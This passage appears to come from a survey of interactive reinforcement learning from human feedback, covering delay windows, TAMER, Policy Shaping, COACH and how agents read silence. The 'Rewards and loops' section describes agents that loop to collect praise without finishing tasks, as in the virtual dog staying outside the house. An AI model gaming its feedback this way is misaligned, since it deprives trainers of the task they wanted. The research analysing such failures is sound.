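Here h is the trainer's signal. In Mountain Car, only the prediction for the blend had to match the signal. In Deep TAMER, the agent moves its prediction for every action in the window towards the full signal, and the weight determines how strongly. The agent also stores every signal with the actions it might refer to, and keeps training on them between signals. This reuse let the network learn more from each of the roughly 1,000 signals in a session.

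For Bowling, Warnell and colleagues chose a uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds, a much wider window than in Mountain Car. The game ran at about 20 actions a second, so each signal applied to about 76 actions, with a weight of about 0.013 each. Trainers typically gave one signal every 25 actions, so an average action fell within the windows of about three signals. The agent could hardly have picked out a single mistimed key press. But few actions in Bowling affect the score. The player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once, and otherwise mostly waits.

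Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two reinforcement learning algorithms and the original TAMER, which five other people trained, learned nothing useful in the same amount of time. The original TAMER had to apply its weighted sum directly to the images, so it failed because of its model, not because of how it handled delay.

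### Is the delay known and stable?

The appropriate window depends on the task. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people train agents in a bowling game and two maze games. Trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the researchers matched each rating to what the agent had been doing a fixed time earlier. After trying the games themselves, the researchers chose a delay of 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the mazes. Two seconds is more than three times the longest delay that the Mountain Car density allows. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* had concluded in 2021 that the best density was unclear and researchers had hardly explored the question.

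In the mazes, GUIDE agents reached success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than a version of Deep TAMER adapted to these games. This does not show that a fixed shift is better than a delay window, because GUIDE also learned from the game's own reward and used continuous ratings, whereas Deep TAMER used separate "good" and "bad" signals. The researchers had also shortened Deep TAMER's window for the mazes, so that it covered only actions from 0.2 to 1 second before a signal. If its trainers also typically took a second to react, almost all the credit went to actions that came after the one they meant.

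A fixed shift also assumes that everyone is equally fast. Zhang and colleagues measured each trainer's reflexes before the experiment, and those with quicker reflexes tended to produce better agents in the faster maze game, a chase. The researchers suggest that quick reactions brought the feedback closer to the right actions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they compared six cognitive tests with three games, and some relationships will appear by chance. They applied the same shift to everyone, although they had a reflex time for each trainer. A reflex test would measure only part of the delay, since clicking when a screen turns green doesn't require judging an agent.

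An exact density for the delays may not be necessary. In simulations, Arakawa and colleagues found that their algorithm still learned when the real delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. This suggests that moderate errors are tolerable, but if the window excludes the right action altogether, the agent can't credit the signal to that action.

Part of the delay can come from the agent. In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, assuming that feedback delays were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The robot needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so the trainer might still be watching the old movement after the software had recorded a new action. Feedback then went to the wrong action. They lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and all other actions to 1.5 seconds, without widening the assumed range of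 delays. They also had the robot repeat its previous action whenever its predictions were tied. Nexi learned five behaviours, such as approaching an object and turning away from it, but the only trainer was Knox, who knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

Later studies have mostly continued to assume a delay. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which used spoken feedback, divided credit with a gamma density, a curve with an early peak and a long tail. This curve fits measured reaction times better than a uniform density does, but the researchers still had to choose it in advance. COACH, the algorithm from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, combines a fixed time shift with a fading trace of earlier actions.

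In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recorded ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that trainers often rated similar behaviour very differently. They attribute this to trainers' rising standards. Their method compares ratings only within windows of about 5 seconds, during which a trainer's standards should hardly change. The ten ratings in each window form 45 pairs. The agent learns which behaviour in each pair the trainer rated higher, and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties.

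If the agent assumes the wrong delay, it could produce the same inconsistency, because similar behaviour would receive ratings meant for earlier behaviour. Ji and Chen's plots show how ratings vary among similar clips but not when the trainer gave them, so the plots can't separate the two explanations. Comparing nearby ratings corrects for changing standards, but not for ratings that the agent has matched to the wrong moment.

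### Signals that come early, and mistakes that build up

A delay density assigns credit only to actions already taken, but people also comment on actions they expect, as the trainers of Sophie, the kitchen robot, did. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) compares this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The shout is about what the child may do next, since the child has done nothing wrong yet.

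Knox and colleagues proposed that the robot announce its next action aloud while carrying out the current one. The trainer would have two extra buttons for judging the announcement, and the agent would divide this feedback among recent announcements just as it divides ordinary feedback among recent actions. Both kinds of feedback would train the same model. A robot could then learn to avoid a harmful action without ever performing it. They had built a prototype but had not yet compared it with ordinary TAMER. The extra buttons also make the trainer do some of the sorting that the algorithm was supposed to do.

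TAMER's assumption that each signal has one target is also doubtful when a mistake develops gradually. Knox and Stone accepted that the assumption would sometimes be wrong, but expected little harm because the method spreads credit over neighbouring actions. That is reasonable if the trainer objects to half a second of driving, but it does not help if a car has been drifting towards the edge of the road for several seconds and the trainer reacts only when a crash is close.

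*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies late signals from trainers who took over the controls of a simulated car. Some takeovers were late because the trainer did not react in time, and others because the trainer had seen the mistake and was waiting to see whether the car would recover. Measuring reaction time would not predict the second kind of delay. A late takeover shows the agent how to escape a crash but not how to avoid drifting toward one.

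The method asks the trainer to rate afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that the trainer could no longer prevent. The agent uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that an attentive trainer let pass was probably fine, and one that even an inattentive trainer interrupted was probably bad. The agent learns a penalty for each action, so that the penalties in the bad stretch add up to more than those in the good one. If the two totals are C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first stretch is worse is e^C₁ ÷ (e^C₁ + e^C₂). Over many comparisons, the actions that keep appearing in bad stretches acquire higher penalties, so the agent never has to decide which single action caused a takeover.

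On a simulated highway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for an agent that only copied what trainers did after taking over. Another method, which treated the moments before a takeover as bad and earlier driving as good, failed in every run because much of that earlier driving already contained the mistake. The benefit was smaller at a simulated intersection, where the failure rate was 40% instead of 45% and the car completed its turn no more often.

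Zhu and colleagues also directly measured how late takeovers affect learning, using a simulated humanoid and an oracle in place of a person. An agent that learned by copying scored 4,165 when the takeovers were prompt and about a fifth less, 3,343, when they were late, with the same number of examples in each case.

The ratings take up more of the trainer's attention, and the highway experiment involved over 2,200 takeovers. Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the ratings with the level of lateness they had asked the trainer to aim for. The failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, which was still lower than with any other method they tested. They leave estimating the delay automatically to future work.

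## What does a brief signal tell the agent?

An agent that knows which action a "good" refers to must still decide what the trainer meant by it. Suppose the cup-sorting robot carries a red cup to the left and the trainer presses "good". Researchers have built algorithms around four interpretations of that press.

| Interpretation | What the robot takes "good" to mean | Typical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
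| Reward | Moving left earned a point, and points are worth collecting | Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Label | Moving left deserves a score of 1 in this state | TAMER |
| Evidence | Moving left is probably the right action in this state | Policy Shaping |
| Comparison | Moving left is better than what the robot usually does in this state | COACH |

In a task with a single choice, all four would make the robot move left more often. Their effects differ in longer tasks, where the robot can return to an earlier state, the trainer makes mistakes and the robot's behaviour improves over time.

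### Rewards and loops

An agent that treats "good" as a reward tries to collect as many "good" signals as it can. Suppose the trainer presses "good", worth 1, whenever the robot moves a red cup left and again when it releases the cup in the left bin, which ends the trial. The trainer ignores moves to the right. At the left bin, the robot can release the cup for a reward of 1, or it can keep moving the cup right and then left, collecting another "good" on each move left. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving back and forth is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, so the robot never releases the cup. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

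Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into this problem in *Policy Shaping* (2013) when they added a simulated trainer's feedback to the coded rewards of two small video games. In Frogger, where a frog crosses a busy road, the agent could get stuck in endless loops if each signal was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came close.

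A trainer can remove the robot's loop by pressing "bad", worth −1, whenever the robot moves right. Each round trip then starts with a loss of 1 and brings in only 0.9. Rewarding only the finished job would also remove the loop. So whether loops matter in practice depends on how people give feedback.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a virtual dog that had to follow a path around a garden and into a house. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to "a few delicious treats" (+1). The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step loop in which a dog walks most of the way along the path, cuts back through the garden to the start and never enters the house. The loop's total averaged +1.20,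 because people rewarded the good steps more than they punished the trespassing. For 36 of the 39 participants, at least one loop had a positive total. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, found only one participant whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

In a later experiment, 41 people trained one dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of game time, the same loop no longer earned significantly more than zero. But participants still rewarded correct steps along the path, at about 0.43 on average, so other loops could still have earned positive reward.

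The strongest evidence comes from three further studies, in which 540 people trained agents that did learn from their feedback. Some agents maximised reward, while others used the feedback to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the inferring agents reliably learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers stayed outside and collected praise, and their trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response. Agents that planned ahead using a map of the grid were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops.

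Treating feedback as reward can work. When Ho and colleagues used a simulated trainer that rewarded only entering the house and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards, every type of agent learned the task. But few people give feedback this way, even when the agent's behaviour shows that their approach is failing.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. In one version of the dog experiment, half of the participants gave physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half gave verbal feedback, ranging from harsh scolding to strong praise. The researchers found no difference in how the two groups taught. Similarly, *Punishment* found that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the offender worse off. In machine learning, *A Unified Framework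 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical contribution of research on learning from trainers is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

### Labels on actions

TAMER avoids these loops because it ignores future feedback. It treats each signal as a label, a sample of the score the trainer thinks the action deserves.

This works if "good" means that the action was correct, but people don't always use it that way. Ho and colleagues grouped participants in the first dog experiment by their pattern of feedback and found two large groups. About 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task in their own words, so they had understood the goal. They may have wanted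 to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

These trainers used "good" to mean "allowed", so an agent that learned their scores would rate walking towards the house about the same as walking away from it. Misinterpreting a signal can therefore cause problems other than loops. Even an agent that never looks ahead can fail if it mistakes permission for a recommendation.

A signal can also be wrong because the trainer misjudged the action or pressed the wrong key. Averaging over many signals reduces the effect of these mistakes, but an agent that receives only one or two signals about an action needs a way to decide how much to trust them.

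### Evidence about the right action

Policy Shaping addresses this by treating each signal as evidence that may be mistaken. Griffith and colleagues use C for the probability that a signal is correct, and d for the number of "good" signals minus the number of "bad" signals that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is good is then:

P(good) = C^d ÷ (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

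The formula is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Before any feedback, d is 0 and the odds are even, so the probability is 0.5. Each net "good" multiplies the odds by C ÷ (1 − C), which is 9 when C = 0.9. One net "good" then gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, and two give 81 to 1, or about 0.99. One net "bad" gives a probability of 0.10. If the trainer is less reliable and C is 0.55, it takes ten net "good" signals to reach 0.88. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the agent learns nothing from any number of signals.

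The agent combines this evidence with what it has learned from the task's coded reward. It multiplies each action's probability under its own policy by a weight based on the feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action is right in each state, so a "good" for one action also counts against the others. Suppose the robot is holding a red cup and favours the wrong direction after some bad luck. It then receives one "good" for moving left, with C = 0.9.

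| Action | Robot's own policy | Weight from feedback | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Move right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A second "good" would raise the probability of moving left to 0.97. If the robot had strong evidence of its own that moving right was better, the same signal would have less effect.

Without the assumption that only one action is correct, moving right would keep a neutral weight of 0.5, because nobody has judged it. The products would be 0.27 for left and 0.35 for right, so the robot would still choose left only 44% of the time. In this more cautious version, praise can at most double an action's weight relative to one with no feedback, while criticism can reduce its weight almost to zero.

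Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping on Pac-Man and Frogger, with an oracle giving the feedback. On their scale, 0 is the result of learning without feedback and 1 is the best possible result. When the oracle judged every action correctly, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Reward shaping, which adds feedback to the coded reward, scored 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of the signals were correct, Policy Shaping did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent without feedback (−0.01), but reward shaping did much worse (−0.47).

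The comparison gave Policy Shaping an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true value of C in each condition but tuned the other methods only for perfect feedback. Even so, reward shaping was slightly ahead in Pac-Man, at 0.17 against 0.13, when half of the actions received feedback and 80% of that feedback was correct.

With real trainers, the agent has to estimate C. When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate to 0.55 and the true value was 0.8, the agent learned almost as if it had no feedback. Setting the estimate to 1 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky. A single mistaken "bad" then gives the right action a probability of zero, regardless of the agent's own experience. The researchers recommend an estimate slightly above the true value.

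The formula also treats every signal as independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If someone presses "good" three times to emphasize one opinion, the formula with C = 0.9 gives a probability of 0.999 that the action is good.

Policy Shaping says it avoids converting feedback signals into values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that counting the signals does convert them. The count is a number, but the agent uses it only to compare actions in the same state. The agent never adds up the feedback it expects later, so it has no reason to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise.

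Cederborg and colleagues also tested Policy Shaping with people, setting C to 0.7. The 26 volunteers judged recorded Pac-Man moves on two boards. During learning, agents that used this feedback averaged 462 points per game on one board and 413 on the other, compared with 426 and 354 without feedback and 444 and 372 with feedback from an oracle. The oracle criticised any move that differed from its single winning policy, while people recognised several ways to win.

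A table of counts works only if the agent meets the same states repeatedly, which a robot with a camera may never do. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaced the table with a neural network that predicts whether an action is good in states where nobody has given feedback. In simulations, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

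*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated that people's feedback in a live session responds to the agent's progress. Cederborg's volunteers could not respond this way because they judged recordings. MacGlashan's team asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. Participants watched three attempts and judged every step on a slider from −50 to 50.

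In the third attempt, everyone saw the dog avoid the forbidden squares but take a longer route than necessary. In the first two attempts, one group had seen the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, another had seen it take the same longer route, and a third had seen it take the best route. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third attempt.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
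|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it was not. Tiredness could explain feedback that tapers off, but it can't explain a change from criticism to praise. An agent that averaged these signals into one fixed score would lose the information about improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), is a good model of such feedback. Suppose dropping a cup in the wrong bin is worth 0, flinging it into the right bin is worth 0.5, and setting it down gently there is worth 1. If the robot almost always picks the wrong bin, V(s) is close to 0, so flinging has an advantage of about +0.5 and deserves a "good". Once the robot almost always sets cups down gently in the right bin, V(s) is close to 1, so flinging has an advantage of about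 −0.5 and deserves a "bad".

The advantage function only partly matches the feedback people give. It predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that repeats its usual behaviour, and the harshest feedback for a dog that gets worse. In the experiment, people criticised the unchanged dog at least as strongly as the one that got worse, though the difference was not significant. The advantage function also predicts no praise for an agent that already performs perfectly, but Ho's participants still rewarded correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour. People seem to judge both how good an action is and whether it is an improvement.

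### How COACH learns

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds on a common type of reinforcement learning algorithm with two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes the place of the critic. After feedback f on action a in state s, the agent changes the numbers that define its policy, θ, by:

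Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) ÷ π(s,a)

Here α is the step size, π(s,a) is the probability of choosing the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

Suppose the robot has one preference number for moving left and one for moving right. Both are 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, a "good" for moving left raises the left preference by 0.25 and lowers the right one by 0.25, which raises the probability of moving left to 0.62. Any "good" makes the action more likely and any "bad" makes it less likely, whatever signals the agent received before.

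If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better. To give such feedback exactly, the trainer would need to know how likely the agent is to choose each action. In practice, trainers estimate these probabilities by watching what the agent does.

COACH deals with late signals in two ways. It applies each signal to the action taken d steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, a running record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at every step:

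e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) ÷ π(s,a), using the state and action from d steps ago

The agent then changes θ by α × f × e. Only one action gets credit when λ = 0, but earlier actions also get some when λ is higher. The agent can keep several traces at once and let the trainer choose between a short trace and a long one.

Scaling feedback by the gradient of the policy makes firmly established habits hard to correct. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* notes that this scaling weakens feedback when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1. In the cup example, if the robot moves right 99% of the time, a "bad" for moving right changes each preference by only 0.005, compared with 0.25 before. The trainer would have to repeat the criticism many times. Dividing by π(s,a), as COACH does, removes the problem for rare actions but not for habitual ones.

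MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a simulated grid. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three kinds of programmed feedback.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal, penalties on bad squares | Learned best | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| An extra reward for every correct action | Fell into loops | Learned best | Almost as good as TAMER |
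| The advantage of each action | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best when the feedback matched its interpretation. COACH handled other kinds of feedback best, though it needed a trace when the rewards were delayed. The feedback came from programs, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent misinterprets a signal, but not how often people give each kind of feedback.

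### The robot trials

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4. Each signal applied to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. For −1 and +1, the trace faded by half in less than half a second. For +4, it took almost four minutes to fade by half, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions. Their variant of COACH changed the action preferences directly, without scaling by the gradient of the policy.

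The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a ball, and two combined several skills. For one of the combined behaviours, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

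The researchers reproduced the forgetting in a small test. They first taught TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer pressed "good" once, and the robot started to move.

TAMER had treated the single press as a new estimate of what staying still was worth. If it had been predicting 5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward, a "good" worth 1 would have lowered the prediction for staying still. Once that prediction dropped below the one for moving forward, the robot changed its behaviour. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal strengthens the action. People often give less praise as an agent improves, so a trainer could cause this unlearning in TAMER without making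 a mistake.

The trials provide weaker evidence of how COACH would work for ordinary users. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately varied the strength of the feedback and reduced it as the robot improved. COACH was designed to use these strategies.

### What a slider adds

An agent that treats feedback as an advantage could use the strength of a signal to learn which improvements matter most. A slider lets people express that strength more precisely than two buttons do, but they may not use the extra precision. In the first dog experiment, Ho and colleagues found that 79% of answers lay within 0.05 of one of the slider's five labelled points. They replaced the slider with five buttons for the live training studies.

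One press on a five-button scale carries at most 2.3 bits, when people use all five buttons equally often, compared with one bit for "good" or "bad". A slider's positions between the labels add little if trainers rarely choose them, and they would be hard to interpret if trainers' standards changed, as Ji and Chen saw in GUIDE's ratings. A few clearly labeled buttons probably capture most of what a slider offers, with less work for the trainer.

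### Saying which way to change

A different kind of signal can help more than a finer scale. In CueLearner, the trainer tells the agent how to improve an action, using cues such as "more to the left". A neural network learns to predict the cue for any state and action. If a walking robot is about to head too far to the right, the network predicts a small turn to the left. The agent applies this correction, uses the network to predict another for the new heading, and repeats this until the predicted change is negligible. Once trained, the network can guide the agent without further help from the trainer.

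*CueLearner* tested this in a billiards game and with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Each agent also learned from a coded reward that it rarely received. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the number of training steps by about a third, and it took five times as many "good" or "bad" labels to get the same benefit. In the walking task, the agent needed 350 to 500 cues, or almost ten times as many "good" or "bad" labels.

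Part of the gap arises because most random actions are bad. In billiards, a shot counted as "good" if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction, which is true of only one random shot in 36. A trainer judging random shots would therefore press "bad" almost every time, and each label would carry about 0.2 bits. Cues carry about one bit each because they divide the bad shots roughly evenly between "turn left" and "turn right". That ratio is close to the fivefold difference in billiards. In the walking task, where the tolerance was 20 degrees, the same calculation gives only a twofold difference, much less than the tenfold gap. The direction of a correction may also be easier for a network to apply to new situations.

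The researchers collected 500 cues from a person in less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per cue. The agent needs more "good" or "bad" labels than cues, so each label would have to take less than about one second in billiards and half a second in the walking task to use no more of the trainer's time. That is close to the limit of human reaction time, without counting the time needed to judge the action. Cues therefore look like a good use of attention, but the evidence is indirect. The label counts come from oracles that never make mistakes, the researchers gave the human cues themselves, and they did not time people giving labels in the same tasks.

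Cues can also adjust a trained policy to a user's wishes. After about 500 cues, the walking robot passed obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time, up from 48%. Cues were less useful when the robot needed large changes. In an unfamiliar building with narrow corridors and doorways, the original policy succeeded in 68% of attempts. When the researchers allowed corrections of up to 180 degrees, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%.

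A trainer who knows the right action can name it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a comparison by Krening and Feigh in which advice about what to do led to better performance than "good" or "bad" feedback, took less training time and gave people a better experience. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) tested spoken advice with people and also found that it could outperform Policy Shaping. In these cases, giving the richer signal took the trainer no more effort overall. But a cue such as "more gently" works even when the trainer doesn't know how much force the robot should use.

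## What should an agent infer from silence?

Trainers often don't react to an agent's actions. Even volunteers whose only task was to judge Pac-Man recordings for Cederborg and colleagues stayed silent 30% of the time. If the cup-sorting robot moves a red cup to the left and gets no reaction, the trainer may be satisfied, or may be withholding praise because the move was wrong. The trainer may also be undecided, bored or out of the room.

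Some researchers call a withheld signal "implicit feedback". *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) uses the same term for facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice, which a trainer may produce without pressing a button.

### Ignoring silence

The simplest rule is to learn nothing from silence. TAMER skips its update when there is no signal. Knox and Stone explain that this is because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have quit, satisfied with the result. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* notes that COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback.

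If an agent counts silence as a reward of 0 and averages all the responses to an action, each silence weakens the trainer's earlier judgements, even though the trainer hasn't withdrawn them. One "good" (+1) followed by nine silences averages 0.1, and one "bad" (−1) followed by nine silences averages −0.1.

An agent that ignores silence can't misread it, but it keeps choosing the actions it already rates highest, so it is likely to repeat a mistake when the trainer gives no feedback. It also wastes information if the trainer's silences follow a pattern.

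### Silence as evidence

Suppose a right action is as likely as a wrong one, and a watching trainer stays silent after 70% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong actions, the trainer lets 70 right ones and 20 wrong ones pass. The probability that an action was right, given silence, is therefore:

P(right | silence) = 70 ÷ (70 + 20) = 0.78

If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the trainer stays silent after 70% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, silence raises the probability that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.78. That makes silence as informative as a "good" from a trainer who is correct 78% of the time. If the trainer instead stays silent after 20% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability to 0.22. If the two rates are equal, the probability stays at 0.5 and the agent loses nothing by ignoring silence.

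Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built two algorithms on this reasoning. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed right and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong:

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

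P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

With ε = 0.1, the rates of 70% and 20% become 65% and 25%, and silence raises the probability that the action was right to 0.72 instead of 0.78.

The first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), stores the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants in a given situation. After every response, including silence, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the trainer would respond that way if that action were the right one. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

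Suppose an agent has four possible actions, each with a 0.25 probability of being correct, and it moves left without getting a response. If the trainer never misjudges an action and stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, the probability that moving left was correct falls to 0.04. If the trainer instead stays silent after 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, the probability rises to 0.75.

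SABL has to know the silence rates in advance. The second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates them during training. Explicit signals soon reveal the right action in some situations, and the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It uses these rates to interpret silence elsewhere, which improves its estimate of the right actions, and repeats the process until its policy stops changing. In each round, it chooses the action with the highest score in each situation:

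score = α × (number of "good" − number of "bad") + β × (number of silences)

The weight α depends on how often the trainer makes mistakes. The weight β is positive if silence is more common after right actions and negative if it is more common after wrong ones. If the agent knew that the rates were 70% and 20% and that ε was 0.1, α would be ln 9, or 2.2, and β would be ln(0.65 ÷ 0.25), or 0.96. A silence would then count for a little less than half of a "good". In practice, I-SABL averages over all possible rates, weighted by how well they fit the history. β therefore starts near zero, and the agent learns almost nothing from silence at first.

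### What silence meant in the dog-training studies

Loftin's team tested both algorithms online. Participants trained a virtual dog to chase rats that appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around a field. The dog could run in four directions, and participants could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that averaged rewards and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as 0. SABL's gain came from treating "good" and "bad" as evidence instead of rewards to average. The researchers had set its two silence rates equal, which made it ignore silence, so we can learn little from this result about the value of interpreting silence.

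The second study is more relevant here because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Twenty-six people finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned a completely correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two did not differ significantly in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the policy right. I-SABL's advantage appeared later, when it had received enough explicit signals to infer what a trainer's silence meant.

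Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified trainers by whether they responded to more than half of correct actions and more than half of incorrect ones. The researchers also ran studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The counts below are of training sessions, and the counts for paid workers come from the first three Mechanical Turk studies.

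| Pattern | Usually responds to | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Right and wrong actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Right actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The trainer in the worked example is unusual in being punishment-focused, mostly staying silent after right actions. When a trainer in these studies was silent much more often after either right or wrong actions, the silence nearly always meant disapproval.

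The volunteers included many experienced dog trainers, who often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore mistakes. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. In the second, only four participants had never trained a dog, and about three quarters of sessions were reward-focused. I-SABL therefore succeeded with the people whose silence was most informative. It would probably help less with trainers like the paid workers, who mostly responded to everything. However, the figures for paid workers exclude sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the policy, which may have removed some quieter trainers.

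Misreading silence can be much worse than ignoring it. In a simulated grid with 192 possible policies, Loftin and colleagues measured how many steps an agent needed to identify the policy a simulated trainer was teaching. The trainers gave no feedback on 90% of one kind of action and 10% of the other.

| What the agent assumed | Steps with a reward-focused trainer | Steps with a punishment-focused trainer |
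|---|---|---|
| The trainer's true pattern | 65 | 51 |
| Nothing, and learned the pattern (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| A balanced trainer, so silence meant nothing | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite pattern | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |

With the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed about 15 explicit signals, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As the agent improved, the punishment-focused trainer had fewer mistakes to punish, and the agent correctly took the growing silence as approval. This strategy takes the least effort from the trainer, but few people used it. The simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assumed, so the gains would probably be smaller with real trainers.

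### Silence from an undecided trainer

I-SABL assumes that every action is either right or wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) points out that a trainer may not know the best action, and may stay silent out of confusion or because an action was neither good nor bad. In the paper's model, "good" becomes less likely and "bad" more likely as an action gets further from the trainer's favourite. The agent learns how quickly these probabilities change.

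In a test of the method by He and colleagues, 40 students taught a lamp their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking. The method found the preferred level in about 6.0 steps per activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 7.9 when students set the brightness themselves. It also beat I-SABL in a separate dog-training experiment with 40 trainers.

These results don't show that the agent recognized indecision. An undecided trainer should be silent most often about middling actions, but in this model the chance of silence can't peak in the middle, because it only rises or only falls from the best action to the worst. The improvement may come entirely from the graded treatment of "good" and "bad". In the lamp experiment, students could also press a button labelled "No Feedback", which made silence a deliberate third answer and removed any doubt about whether they were paying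 attention.

### Telling people what silence means

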